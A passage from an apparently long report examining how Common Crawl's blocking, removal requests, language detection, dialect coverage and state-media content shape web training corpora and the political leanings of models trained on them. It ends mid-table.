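A block has no effect on text that a crawler has already collected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled 25,000 pages from every FineWeb-Edu release since 2015 and checked whether CCBot could still fetch them in August 2025. Over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that were now off limits. They sampled only from the million most visited sites, where blocks are more common, so the share for the whole corpus is probably lower.

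Publishers have asked Common Crawl to delete their articles. Reisner's investigation for The Atlantic, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (2025), examined what happened to those requests. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* recounts that the New York Times asked for removal in July 2023 and a Danish rights group a year later. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish group that about half of its members' content had been removed. Reisner still found large numbers of articles from the Times and the group's members, and the storage system's records showed no change to any content file since 2016. Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, though most of those crawls contain Times articles.

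Common Crawl's executive director rejected the charge that the organization had lied to publishers. In *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), he explained that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without damaging them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl instead leaves that publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones in the archive's public tools and indexes. The two sides disagree about what Common Crawl told publishers but agree that the old files remain. A developer who processes whole snapshots reads those files directly and so still gets the hidden articles.

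Since September 2025, Common Crawl has also published a registry of the legal requests it receives, so that users of its data know what owners want left out (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry includes requests from the BBC, the Guardian, the Financial Times and Reuters, and a single entry from a US trade association covers more than 900 news sites (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Developers could use the registry to filter old snapshots as well as new ones, and whether publishers' past articles stay in future corpora depends largely on how many do so.

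### What blocking means for lock-in

The share of reputable news sites that block Common Crawl rose tenfold in 20 months, far faster than any change in the crawler's own rankings. Highly ranked news sites can therefore leave the crawl when their owners object, but this does not show that neglected sites can get in. Common Crawl's snapshots still hold about 2 billion pages or more, so other URLs have replaced the missing articles, and the crawler picks those URLs by the same scores as before.

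How much a block changes a corpus depends on which snapshots the developer uses. Suppose two news sites, one factual and one unreliable, have each published 10,000 articles a year since 2014, all of which Common Crawl can find. The factual site blocks CCBot at the start of 2024. A corpus that pools every snapshot to the end of 2026 has 100,000 articles from the factual site and 130,000 from the unreliable one, so the factual site still supplies 43% of the two sites' articles, but none about events from 2024 onwards.

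Overall percentages, such as those for FineWeb, do not show this difference between periods. A model trained on the pooled corpus would learn about the 2020 US election from both sites, but about the 2024 election only from the unreliable one. Old snapshots preserve the earlier balance of sources only for earlier subjects.

Pooled corpora also favour long-established publishers. A newspaper with ten years of captures remains in them after it blocks crawlers, while one that started in 2024 and blocked crawlers from the first day is absent. Articles published behind a block may be hard to recover later. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 local news sites in the United States also limit the Internet Archive's access, because they fear that AI companies will take their text from the Archive.

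### Licensing as a way back

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, which the researchers attribute to licensing agreements. These papers differ widely in their politics, so the deals could restore some of the balance that blocking removes. A developer can also give licensed text extra weight in its training data, much as OpenAI gave extra weight to its smaller sources for GPT-3.

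Text that a publisher licenses to OpenAI does not enter Common Crawl, so it is still missing from FineWeb and other public corpora, and from the models that smaller developers and universities train on them. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the licensed text a company uses for training, because an entry in robots.txt shows only that the company's crawler is allowed to access the site.

Publishers without a deal are trying other ways to get paid. In June 2026, some began adding contracts to their websites' terms that allow crawling only for search, and planned to bill AI companies that take more, according to *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026). This approach suits companies that can afford to go to court.

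In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced a service that gives small sites another option by letting its customers charge crawlers for access. An owner can admit each crawler free, block it, or charge it a price set for the whole domain. The service covers Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. A village newspaper could in principle earn money from an AI company by charging for access. But Common Crawl gives its archive away and would have to pay for billions of pages a month out of donations, so setting a price will probably keep a site out of its snapshots as effectively as blocking CCBot.

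## Languages, regions and dialects in crawled text

English is the main language of almost half the pages in Common Crawl's archive, and no other language has nearly as large a share. Feedback from earlier crawls could be part of the reason, but so could several causes unrelated to crawl history.

### Language shares since 2018

Common Crawl's crawler began identifying languages in August 2018. Nagel gives the percentage of pages in each language for the first five years:

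| Language | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0 | 43.8 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 46.6 |
| Russian | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| German | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Japanese | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Chinese | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| French | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Spanish | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Czech | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

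A page counts only towards the language that the detector, CLD2, lists first. By this count, English makes up just under half of Common Crawl's pages, though Baack writes that the majority of its content is English.

The mix of languages in the crawl is not fixed. Russian lost more than a third of its share in four years, and the Chinese share rose 39% and then fell back, while French, Spanish and Czech hardly moved. A steady share can mean that the crawler fetches the same sites every month or that new sites arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, and we can't tell which from these percentages. The swings are also hard to interpret because spam can affect the shares. The spam cluster that the crawler fetched in October 2017 made up 1.5% of that month's crawl, more than all Czech pages combined.

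*Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) gives newer figures from the September 2025 crawl, which was 6.1% Russian, 5.2% Japanese, 2.1% Portuguese and 1.7% Polish. Russian's share had stopped falling, and Japanese had regained about two thirds of the share it lost after 2018. The list leaves out English, but English probably still makes up between 40% and 50%, because the balance between English and other languages moved by only a few points up to August 2026 in the sample that Visokay and colleagues studied.

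### What happened when the starting list changed

Records of web addresses go back further than records of language. Common Crawl publishes the percentage of pages from each continent based on regional endings such as .de or .jp, but endings such as .com belong to no region.

| Year | Main source of URLs | .com and .net | Europe | Asia | South America | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Common Crawl's first crawler | 61.3 | 22.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
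| 2015 | Blekko's lists | 76.5 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 2016 | Occasional donated lists | 68.2 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 2017 | Links, ranked by harmonic centrality | 60.8 | 21.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2018 | The same | 54.5 | 25.8 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| 2022 | The same | 48.9 | 28.2 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0.48 |
| 2026, to March | The same | 45.0 | 29.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 0.61 |

The share of pages with European addresses fell from nearly 23% to under 5% while the crawler worked from Blekko's lists. Two years later it had recovered to 21.5%.

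This is some of the best public evidence on how much a starting list matters. Blekko's choice of URLs cut Europe's share by four fifths, but the share recovered once Common Crawl changed its method. The 2012 and 2017 crawlers produced nearly the same European share, although they used different software and rankings. Their Asian shares differed more.

The recovery does not rule out lock-in, because it came only after Common Crawl intervened. Over the three years that Common Crawl used Blekko's lists, Europe's share fell from 6.0% to 4.7%. The crawler was not following links at the time, so the episode is evidence about dependence on a list, not about the loop between crawling and ranking.

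That loop has been running since 2017. From 2018 to early 2026, Europe's share of the crawl stayed between 26% and 30%, while Asia's rose by half. Asia's share would not have risen so much if the crawl had been locked into its 2018 mix. But Asia's share of the web may have grown even faster, in which case the crawl would still lag behind the web.

A change in the crawler's settings may shift these shares even when the seeds stay the same. British addresses (.uk) fell from 2.4% of pages in 2021 to 0.8% in 2023, then rose to 2.1% in 2024. Brazilian and Australian addresses lost about 60% of their shares and regained them over the same years. Common Crawl's table includes no explanation, but a change in the web itself is unlikely to have reduced all three shares together and then reversed within a year. Many sites in these countries sit under a second shared ending, such as .co.uk or .com.br,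 so the crawler may have treated each of these endings as one domain and applied a single limit to thousands of unrelated sites.

The English share rose between 2021 and 2022, while British and Australian addresses were already declining. A language total therefore may not show a change in whose English the crawl contains.

### Why no yardstick is neutral

Whether English is over-represented in Common Crawl depends on how much of the web is English, and published estimates differ by more than a factor of two. W3Techs (2026), a company that surveys web technology, found English on 49.5% of websites with a known language in March 2026. A month later, OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from an observatory of linguistic diversity online, put English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. The share of English in Common Crawl is slightly below the first estimate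 and about twice the second.

Much of the difference comes from how each survey treats sites in several languages. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) reports that 33.7% of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. At those rates, 100 sites would have about 302 language versions. If 22% of those versions were in English, about 66 of the 100 sites could have an English version.

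W3Techs' figures also show swings that probably didn't happen on the web. *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows German falling from 6.0% of sites in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022 and returning to 6.0% by February 2026. English peaks at 63.6% in January 2022, when German is lowest. In Common Crawl, German stayed between 5.1% and 5.6% from 2018 to 2022. Anyone who compared the two sources in early 2022 would have concluded that Common Crawl had far too little English.

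Comparing Common Crawl only with popular sites introduces a further bias, because English is more common on the most popular sites. W3Techs finds it on 47.3% of the top million sites and 58.6% of the top thousand. Common Crawl gives larger quotas to well-linked domains, which are often popular, so the comparison would hide part of the crawl's language bias.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text a crawler could have found in it. In the September 2025 crawl, Panjabi made up 0.0074% of pages and Welsh 0.0094%, although Panjabi has more than 100 million speakers and Welsh fewer than a million. Many Panjabi speakers in Pakistan write mainly in Urdu, and a different crawl schedule would not find Panjabi pages that were never written. But speaker numbers are still relevant to whose perspectives a model learns, whatever the cause of the gap. The introduction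 to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Project* uses them when it names Hindi, with 500 million speakers, as a language the archive has too little of.

A country registry's full list of domains is a more neutral benchmark because it doesn't depend on links or popularity. In Lawenda's Slovak sample, fewer than a quarter of registered domains appeared in three recent crawls. But registries don't record languages, and many sites don't use a country-code domain. Of the 30,000 Arabic domains that the Qatar Computing Research Institute donated to Common Crawl, only about 15% had a country code, and some of those codes belonged to Montenegro (.me) or Tuvalu (.tv). The regional table above would miss most of these sites.

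### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | Does it depend on earlier crawls? | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Few links into small-language sites | Yes, through the web graph | Compare the sites fetched with a list made without links |
| Choice of seeds | Yes | Start the same crawler from different seeds |
| A request header that prefers English | No | Fetch the same pages with and without it |
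| Servers in Virginia | No | Fetch the same pages from another country |
| Slow responses from distant sites | No | Allow the crawler more time |
| Detectors that miss small languages | No | Have speakers label a sample |

Common Crawl sends each website a request header with its language preferences. Nagel gives the header as "en-US,en;q=0.5", which means American English first and any other English second. OBDILCI estimates that about 15% of all websites are multilingual, and the header makes no difference to the rest. Its effect could still be noticeable, because multilingual sites are more common among the popular sites from which Common Crawl takes more pages.

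Researchers could test the header's effect with existing data. Common Crawl wrote in one crawl announcement that its crawler "now sends again" a header requesting English, so some earlier crawls must have run without it. Comparing the same multilingual sites before and after the change would show how many switched to English. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

The location of the crawler's servers has a similar effect, since some sites choose a language by the visitor's network address. It also affects speed, but the effect is modest. In Nagel's measurements, Chinese addresses (.cn) were the slowest, taking nearly three times as long as American ones (.us) to deliver the same amount of data. But their pages were small, so an average Chinese page took 1.16 seconds, about the same as a German one. Even if the five-second wait between requests to one host starts only after a page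 has arrived, the crawler would fetch just 15% fewer pages an hour from a typical Vietnamese host than from an American one. Slow responses can't explain large gaps between languages unless they also make many fetches fail.

Causes that don't depend on crawl history can still influence later crawls. For example, an Estonian museum might have its site in both English and Estonian. If the crawler's request header specifies English and the server redirects it to the English homepage, the crawler will store mostly links from English pages. The Estonian pages, and the Estonian sites they link to, are then less likely to enter the frontier for the next crawl.

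Public evidence on links is indirect. Ostendorff's results suggest that non-English hosts tend to be less central in the link graph, but the study could not count sites in small languages that no fetched page links to.

### Languages that detectors miss

The detector affects what anyone can know about the text Common Crawl fetches, though it does not decide what is fetched. Developers use similar programs to sort the text afterwards. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tests such programs using web pages on which more than 80 volunteers marked the parts in a language they knew. The benchmark has 373,230 lines of text in 109 languages, though only 78 languages have more than 100 lines.

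The researchers ran eight detectors on these lines and scored each language by F1, which combines two rates. One is the share of a language's lines that the detector finds (recall), and the other is the share of the lines it gives that label that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a detector finds 60 of 100 Welsh lines and mislabels 20 other lines as Welsh, its recall is 0.60, its precision is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. The table gives F1 out of 100, averaged so that every language counts equally.

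| Detector | Languages covered, of 109 | F1 on covered languages | F1 on all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |

CLD2, which produces Common Crawl's language statistics, does fairly well on the languages it covers. Its main weakness is the 41 languages it doesn't cover, whose pages get another language's label or none. GlotLID covers more languages but makes more mistakes on web text. On FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, GlotLID scored 96.5 on the languages it covers, so tests on clean text had made language identification look nearly solved. The blog post announcing Common Crawl's *CommonLID* benchmark (2026) gives examples of the errors. One detector labelled an English footnote about Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a list of French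 hotel-rating terms as Maltese.

Language-detection errors do the most damage to rare languages. If a language makes up 0.001% of pages, and a detector wrongly gives its label to 0.006% of all other pages, mislabelled pages will outnumber genuine ones six to one even if the detector finds every genuine page. That 0.006% is GlotLID's average error rate in the study's widest comparison. The problem was milder in a check of real data by Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), who had speakers read samples from 22 languages in a web corpus for *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*. For most languages, no more than 3% of the texts were in the wrong language, but the figure was 11% for Scottish Gaelic and 31% for Asturian.

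Better language detectors need labelled web text in small languages, and researchers find that text with the detectors they already have. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing detectors to choose pages for their volunteers, because searching random pages for a rare language would have been hopeless. As a result, some volunteers had almost nothing to label. For many small languages the only training text is religious, so detectors recognise scripture more easily than a forum post. Detectors can therefore keep missing a language in pages that have already been crawled because earlier detectors missed it.

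This kind of path dependence is reversible, because the pages are still in the snapshots. In *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem*, Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) searched for particular languages instead of classifying every page. Their method could filter a snapshot in two hours and recovered text in several French-based creoles. *GlotCC* (2024), which built a corpus of minority languages from Common Crawl, extended GlotLID to more than 2,000 language labels.

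A language detector's failure to recognise a language would be harder to reverse if the detector also helped to steer the crawler. *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl* (Ortiz Suarez, 2024) announced a labelling campaign whose ultimate aim was a small classifier to help the crawler make better decisions about which languages to collect. Such a classifier could direct fetches towards Welsh or Amharic, but it could not favour a language it fails to recognise, and pages in that language might lose places in the crawl to pages in languages it does recognise.

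### Whether new seeds raise a language's share

If small languages are scarce because of where the crawler started, adding seed pages in those languages should raise their shares, and the gains should spread as the crawler follows links from the new sites. Common Crawl has tried this at least twice. Some of its older crawl announcements describe exploratory crawls whose starting points included 2 or 3 million pages in 130 less-represented languages.

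The Web Languages Project asks speakers to suggest websites. Ortiz Suarez introduced it in December 2024, acknowledging that the data had "always been biased towards English content". By September 2025, according to Vaughan, 67 people had made 266 contributions, adding more than 4,700 URLs to the seed list. That is several hundred times fewer URLs than in the earlier effort, and far fewer than the 40 million homepages from which Common Crawl started its exploratory crawls in 2023.

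A few seeds could still make a difference to a small language. Irish made up 0.0069% of pages in September 2025, or roughly 150,000 pages in a crawl of 2.2 billion. If volunteers suggested 100 Irish-language sites that the crawler had never visited, and it took 800 pages from each (the limit for unknown hosts in 2022), the number of Irish pages would grow by about half. Adding 80,000 Russian pages would increase the Russian total by less than a tenth of a percent.

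No published measurement shows that the seeds have had such an effect. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) lists the representation of overlooked languages among Common Crawl's aims but gives no figures on progress. Regional shares did not jump after the project began. Asia's share rose from 6.4% to 7.7% between 2023 and 2024, mostly before the first seeds arrived, and then rose by smaller amounts. Norwegian, one of the few smaller languages with figures from both periods, made up 0.33% of pages in 2022 and 0.32% in September 2025.

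We can infer little about lock-in from this absence of evidence, because the seeds are few and regional totals are too coarse to show a change in Irish or Faroese. A better test would compare languages that received many seeds with similar languages that received none, month by month from late 2024. Even this would miss some languages. Of the 42 on Vaughan's list, CLD2 can't recognise seven, including Cornish, Sardinian and Walloon, so the official statistics would not show growth in those seven.

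The Arabic donation of 2026 suggests that sites also drop out of the crawl. The donated domains came from earlier archives, so the crawler had visited each at least once, but the three most recent crawls contained only 8,772 (46%) of the 19,001 that passed the quality checks. Some of the others must have closed or blocked the crawler. The search also looked for exact hostnames, so a site that had dropped "www" would have counted as missing. Still, a single early capture does not guarantee a place in later crawls, which is evidence against the strongest form of lock-in for sites of this kind.

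### The same languages in the Internet Archive's crawls

Comparing Common Crawl with another organisation's crawl of the same web gives a rough check on how much starting points matter. The European HPLT project builds text corpora from Common Crawl and from the Internet Archive, the nonprofit that runs the Wayback Machine. Its first large release, described in *A New Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (2024), combined one Common Crawl snapshot with three of the Archive's broad crawls, WIDE15, WIDE16 and WIDE17.

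WIDE16, the largest of the four crawls, supplied the majority of the text for most languages. Chinese came mainly from WIDE17. Esperanto, Basque and Nepali came mostly from Common Crawl, although its snapshot held only a fifth as much text as WIDE16. The crawls must therefore have had different mixes of languages.

Burchell and colleagues repeated the exercise with far more data, taking 3.7 petabytes from the Internet Archive and 0.8 from Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied less than a fifth of the input but about 60% of the finished text, probably because the Archive also collects images and other media. But the Archive supplied more text than Common Crawl for Chinese, Persian and a few smaller languages.

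A developer who relies on Common Crawl alone therefore gets a different mix of languages from one who also uses the Internet Archive. Seeds are one possible reason, as the Archive may well have started from more Chinese sites, but the crawls also differ in date, size, link-following rules and the kinds of file they keep. Distance is a less likely explanation, because both organisations are American. The comparison between WIDE16 and WIDE17 is more useful, because a single organisation ran both and they still differed in their Chinese content. Published seed lists for those two crawls would allow a direct test of whether seeds explain the difference.

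The Archive's influence on such corpora may now shrink. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) uses the same broad crawls from the Archive but many more Common Crawl snapshots, so gaps in Common Crawl will account for more of what the corpus lacks.

### African American Language in twelve corpora

A crawler may record that a page is in English without recording which group of English speakers it comes from. Language detectors are also bad at telling related varieties apart. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a filter to remove stray English lines from their benchmark and had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, because the filter kept mistaking it for English. When two of their volunteers labeled the same line differently, the disagreement was between two kinds of Arabic more than half the time. Burchell and colleagues avoided that problem by merging all Arabic dialects under one label, which makes the labels more reliable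 but hides how much of each dialect a corpus contains.

To learn about dialects, researchers therefore have to search the finished corpora. In *Data Caricatures*, Nicholas Deas and colleagues looked for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many African Americans speak. AAL has its own grammar, which allows sentences such as "He be driving" for a habitual action. The researchers used the tweet-trained classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4, and counted a document as AAL if that was its most likely label.

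| Corpus | Documents from Common Crawl | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 100% | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 100% | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 78% | 0.12% |
| C4 | 100% | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 100% | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | 0% | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 88% | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 100% | 0.0009% |

African Americans are about an eighth of the US population. Not all of them speak AAL, and few people write web pages as they talk, but these shares are still very small.

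RedPajama-v2 and FineWeb-Edu both come entirely from Common Crawl, but AAL's share is 200 times higher in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, than in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. Most of that difference must arise after the crawl. OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, contains nothing from Common Crawl and has no more AAL than FineWeb, so the scarcity is not unique to text selected by Common Crawl's scheduler. Filtering cannot be the whole explanation either, because AAL makes up less than 0.2% of even the least filtered corpus.

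The true shares may be lower still. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 documents that the classifier had labelled as AAL. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents rated 50–60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those rated more than 90% likely. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Weighting the results by the number of documents at each level suggests that about 42% of the documents rated at least 50% likely would be genuine. If that held for all the labelled documents, AAL would make up about 0.03% of C4 instead of 0.07%. However, the classifier must also miss some genuine AAL, and the study does not show how much.

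Deas and colleagues found that the text resembling AAL included posts by companies' social media accounts imitating the dialect, and a good deal of hip hop. Hip hop lyrics are part of Black culture, but they are written for performance and differ from everyday speech. One lyric the study quotes from C4, with the line "Catch am, catch am!", appears to be in Nigerian Pidgin, so the classifier may also be grouping together the language of two communities on different continents.

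The study reports that more than a quarter of C4's AAL texts may be inappropriate for a language model to generate and may reinforce stereotypes. This figure is uncertain because the three readers hardly agreed on whether a text was appropriate, and agreed no better than chance on whether it was stereotypical. They agreed well on whether a native speaker had written it, so the doubts about authenticity are more reliable than the judgements about harm.

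C4's word blocklist reduced the amount of text in African American Language (AAL) and changed the mix of dialect features in what remained. Before filtering, the most common feature was a missing "is" or "are", as in "he running". Filtering made this feature much rarer but reduced others less. Since the use of these features varies with region and class, the filter may have removed more of some AAL speakers' writing than of others'.

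Some of the scarcity of dialect text arises before a crawler chooses any page. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) puts African American representation at 0.05% for Wikipedia and 6% for news articles, two sources that developers favour. The researchers took their examples of the dialect from tweets, Reddit threads and transcripts of speech. Social media is where people are most likely to write the way they speak, but changing the crawl schedule would not add text from platforms that block the crawler.

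### National varieties

To identify national varieties, researchers can use a cruder clue, the ending of the web address. Jonathan Dunn's Corpus of Global Language Use (2020) sorts Common Crawl text by country this way, so researchers can compare, for example, New Zealand and Indian English. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues credit the corpus with better representation of South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania, but note that nobody checked its language labels by hand.

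Sorting web pages by the country code in their address works better for some countries than for others. Burchell and colleagues found that European languages had the highest share of addresses with a matching country code, while text in many African languages came mostly from addresses with general endings such as .com. A corpus sorted this way misses a Kenyan newspaper with a .com address, and American English is hard to isolate because few American sites use .us.

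The share of pages from British addresses would be about a third as large in a corpus made only from 2023 snapshots as in one made from 2021 snapshots, and the share from Australian addresses would be less than half as large. The simultaneous drop in Brazil suggests that a crawler setting was responsible. If so, this is a rare case in which a crawl rule visibly changed whose English and whose Portuguese was available for training. The change was temporary, so it is an example of bias rather than lock-in.

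There is no comparable record for African American Language (AAL), because the audits start with pages already collected. They can compare one filter with another, but not the pages a crawler fetched with those it found and didn't fetch. Common Crawl doesn't publish a list of the unfetched pages, and even if it did, a classifier could not judge a page's dialect from its address.

A list made independently of any crawler, like the school newspapers that Gururangan and colleagues collected, would avoid this problem. Researchers could match Black-owned newspapers in the United States with other local newspapers of similar age, size and number of inbound links, and compare how often Common Crawl captured each. If the Black-owned papers had fewer captures and were no more likely to block the crawler, something other than link counts would be disadvantaging them. Repeating the comparison without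 matching on links would then show how many more captures they lose because fewer sites link to them. Newspapers are mostly in standard English, so this would measure coverage of a community's press, not its dialect.

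## What models absorb from the make-up of their training text

The share of a language, dialect or political side in a corpus shows only what a model could have learned from. A model can learn at least three things from a community's text: competence, such as the ability to write grammatical Belarusian; knowledge, such as the date of a flood in a Belarusian town; and a tendency to endorse what the text argues, for example that the country's elections are fair.

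One newspaper article can teach a model language, facts and viewpoints, but evidence that a model has learned one of these doesn't show that it has learned the others. A model could learn good Belarusian from government newspapers but almost nothing about the opposition. It could also describe a community's beliefs accurately without ever giving them as its own answer.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) therefore measures values separately from language ability. It uses surveys from 92 countries to calculate the share of people who take the affirmative side on each question. If 70% of a country's people agree with a statement but only 40% of a model's answers in their language do, the gap in values is 30 points, however fluent the answers are.

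What a model absorbs also depends on the stage of training. Developers use web crawls mainly for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a huge corpus. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers use much smaller sets of example answers and ratings to turn the base model into a chatbot.

### Experiments that change the text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested how changing a model's training text affects its political leaning. They continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two 2019 models that are tiny by current standards, on six corpora of about equal size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. Before and after this training, they gave the models the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements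 that produces a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score towards the liberal end, from 2.97 to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller. On average, the Reddit corpora moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news corpora by 0.64. Longer training and more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

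The added text also affected how well the models detected hate speech. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of RoBERTa for this task. On posts about Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 out of 100 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0. On posts about white people, the Reddit version scored slightly higher, 86.9 to 86.2.

Real crawls differ from one another far less than these corpora did. The hyperpartisan share of FineWeb, for instance, rose by about three percentage points between 2020 and 2025. If the effect were proportional, that increase would move the social score by about 0.05 points on a 20-point scale. The effect may not be proportional, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a small change in partisan sources to noticeably alter a model's general politics.

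A newer experiment found a stronger effect on a narrower subject. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and relatively little Chinese in its original data. They used three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and random pages from CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl. They gave each version ordinary post-training in English, then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese.

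If the extra text had no effect, the new version would give the more pro-government answer about half the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and a version trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not and called China a democratic country.

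Overall, all three sets made the answers more favourable, even the random pages, from which the researchers had removed anything matching their state-media collections. Part of the effect therefore came from adding Chinese text of any kind. A crawler that collected more Chinese pages might shift a model's answers about China even if it took nothing from state media.

Both experiments added the new text at the end of pretraining. The same articles might have less influence if they were scattered among trillions of other words. Waight and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3.1 but acknowledge that they cannot tell how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

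Experiments on how models acquire knowledge have a longer history. *Rewriting History* (2025) reviews several, including some that trained models from scratch on fictional biographies and others that tested how repeating or paraphrasing a statement affects whether a model learns it. These experiments can show how a model learns a fact, but not whether it adopts an opinion.

### State media and the languages it supplies

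To find out whether commercial models learn from scripted news in practice, Waight and colleagues compared 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with articles from government scripts and from an app that distributes official news. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

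Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a crawler that skipped all those domains would still collect the other 88%. Quotas and blocks apply to domains and hosts, so they have limited effect on wording that spreads from site to site.

Commercial models had probably learned from some of this text. When given the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, they completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. In a separate test, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects.

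The researchers then tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, since people who write in a country's language may think better of its government for other reasons. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* also found differences by language and by the region where a model was developed, but notes that outsiders can hardly separate the effects of training data, supported languages and moderation rules.

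A language's political leaning can also vary by topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 topics. The gap between Portuguese and Chinese, the two that differed most, narrowed or reversed on some topics. A model's answers about a government in that country's language therefore do not reliably predict its answers about healthcare in the same language.

State media matters most where there is little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures state media's share of FineWeb and FineWeb2, counting both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The last column is the product of the other two.

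| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a great deal, repeats its phrasing, and uses a language that is rare in training data and concentrated in one country. Belarusian and Khmer come close to being such languages. But removing state media from a corpus could make a model somewhat less competent in these languages, since state outlets supply much of the edited prose available in them.

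"Controlled" outlets differ in viewpoint. The category includes both China's Xinhua and Radio Free Asia, which belongs to a US government agency, so two controlled outlets in the same language may give opposite accounts of the same event.

In English, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent broadcasters declined. State media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, while independent broadcasters fell from 0.22% to about 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp fall since 2024 to publishers opting out of crawling. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, but with the 2022 labels the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

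### Political and cultural traces in open corpora

Outsiders cannot compare most commercial models' answers with their training data, but a few developers publish both the model and the data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three such model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled English documents from the training data and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also scored the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and compared these positions with the studied models' answers to 239 policy statements.

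| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
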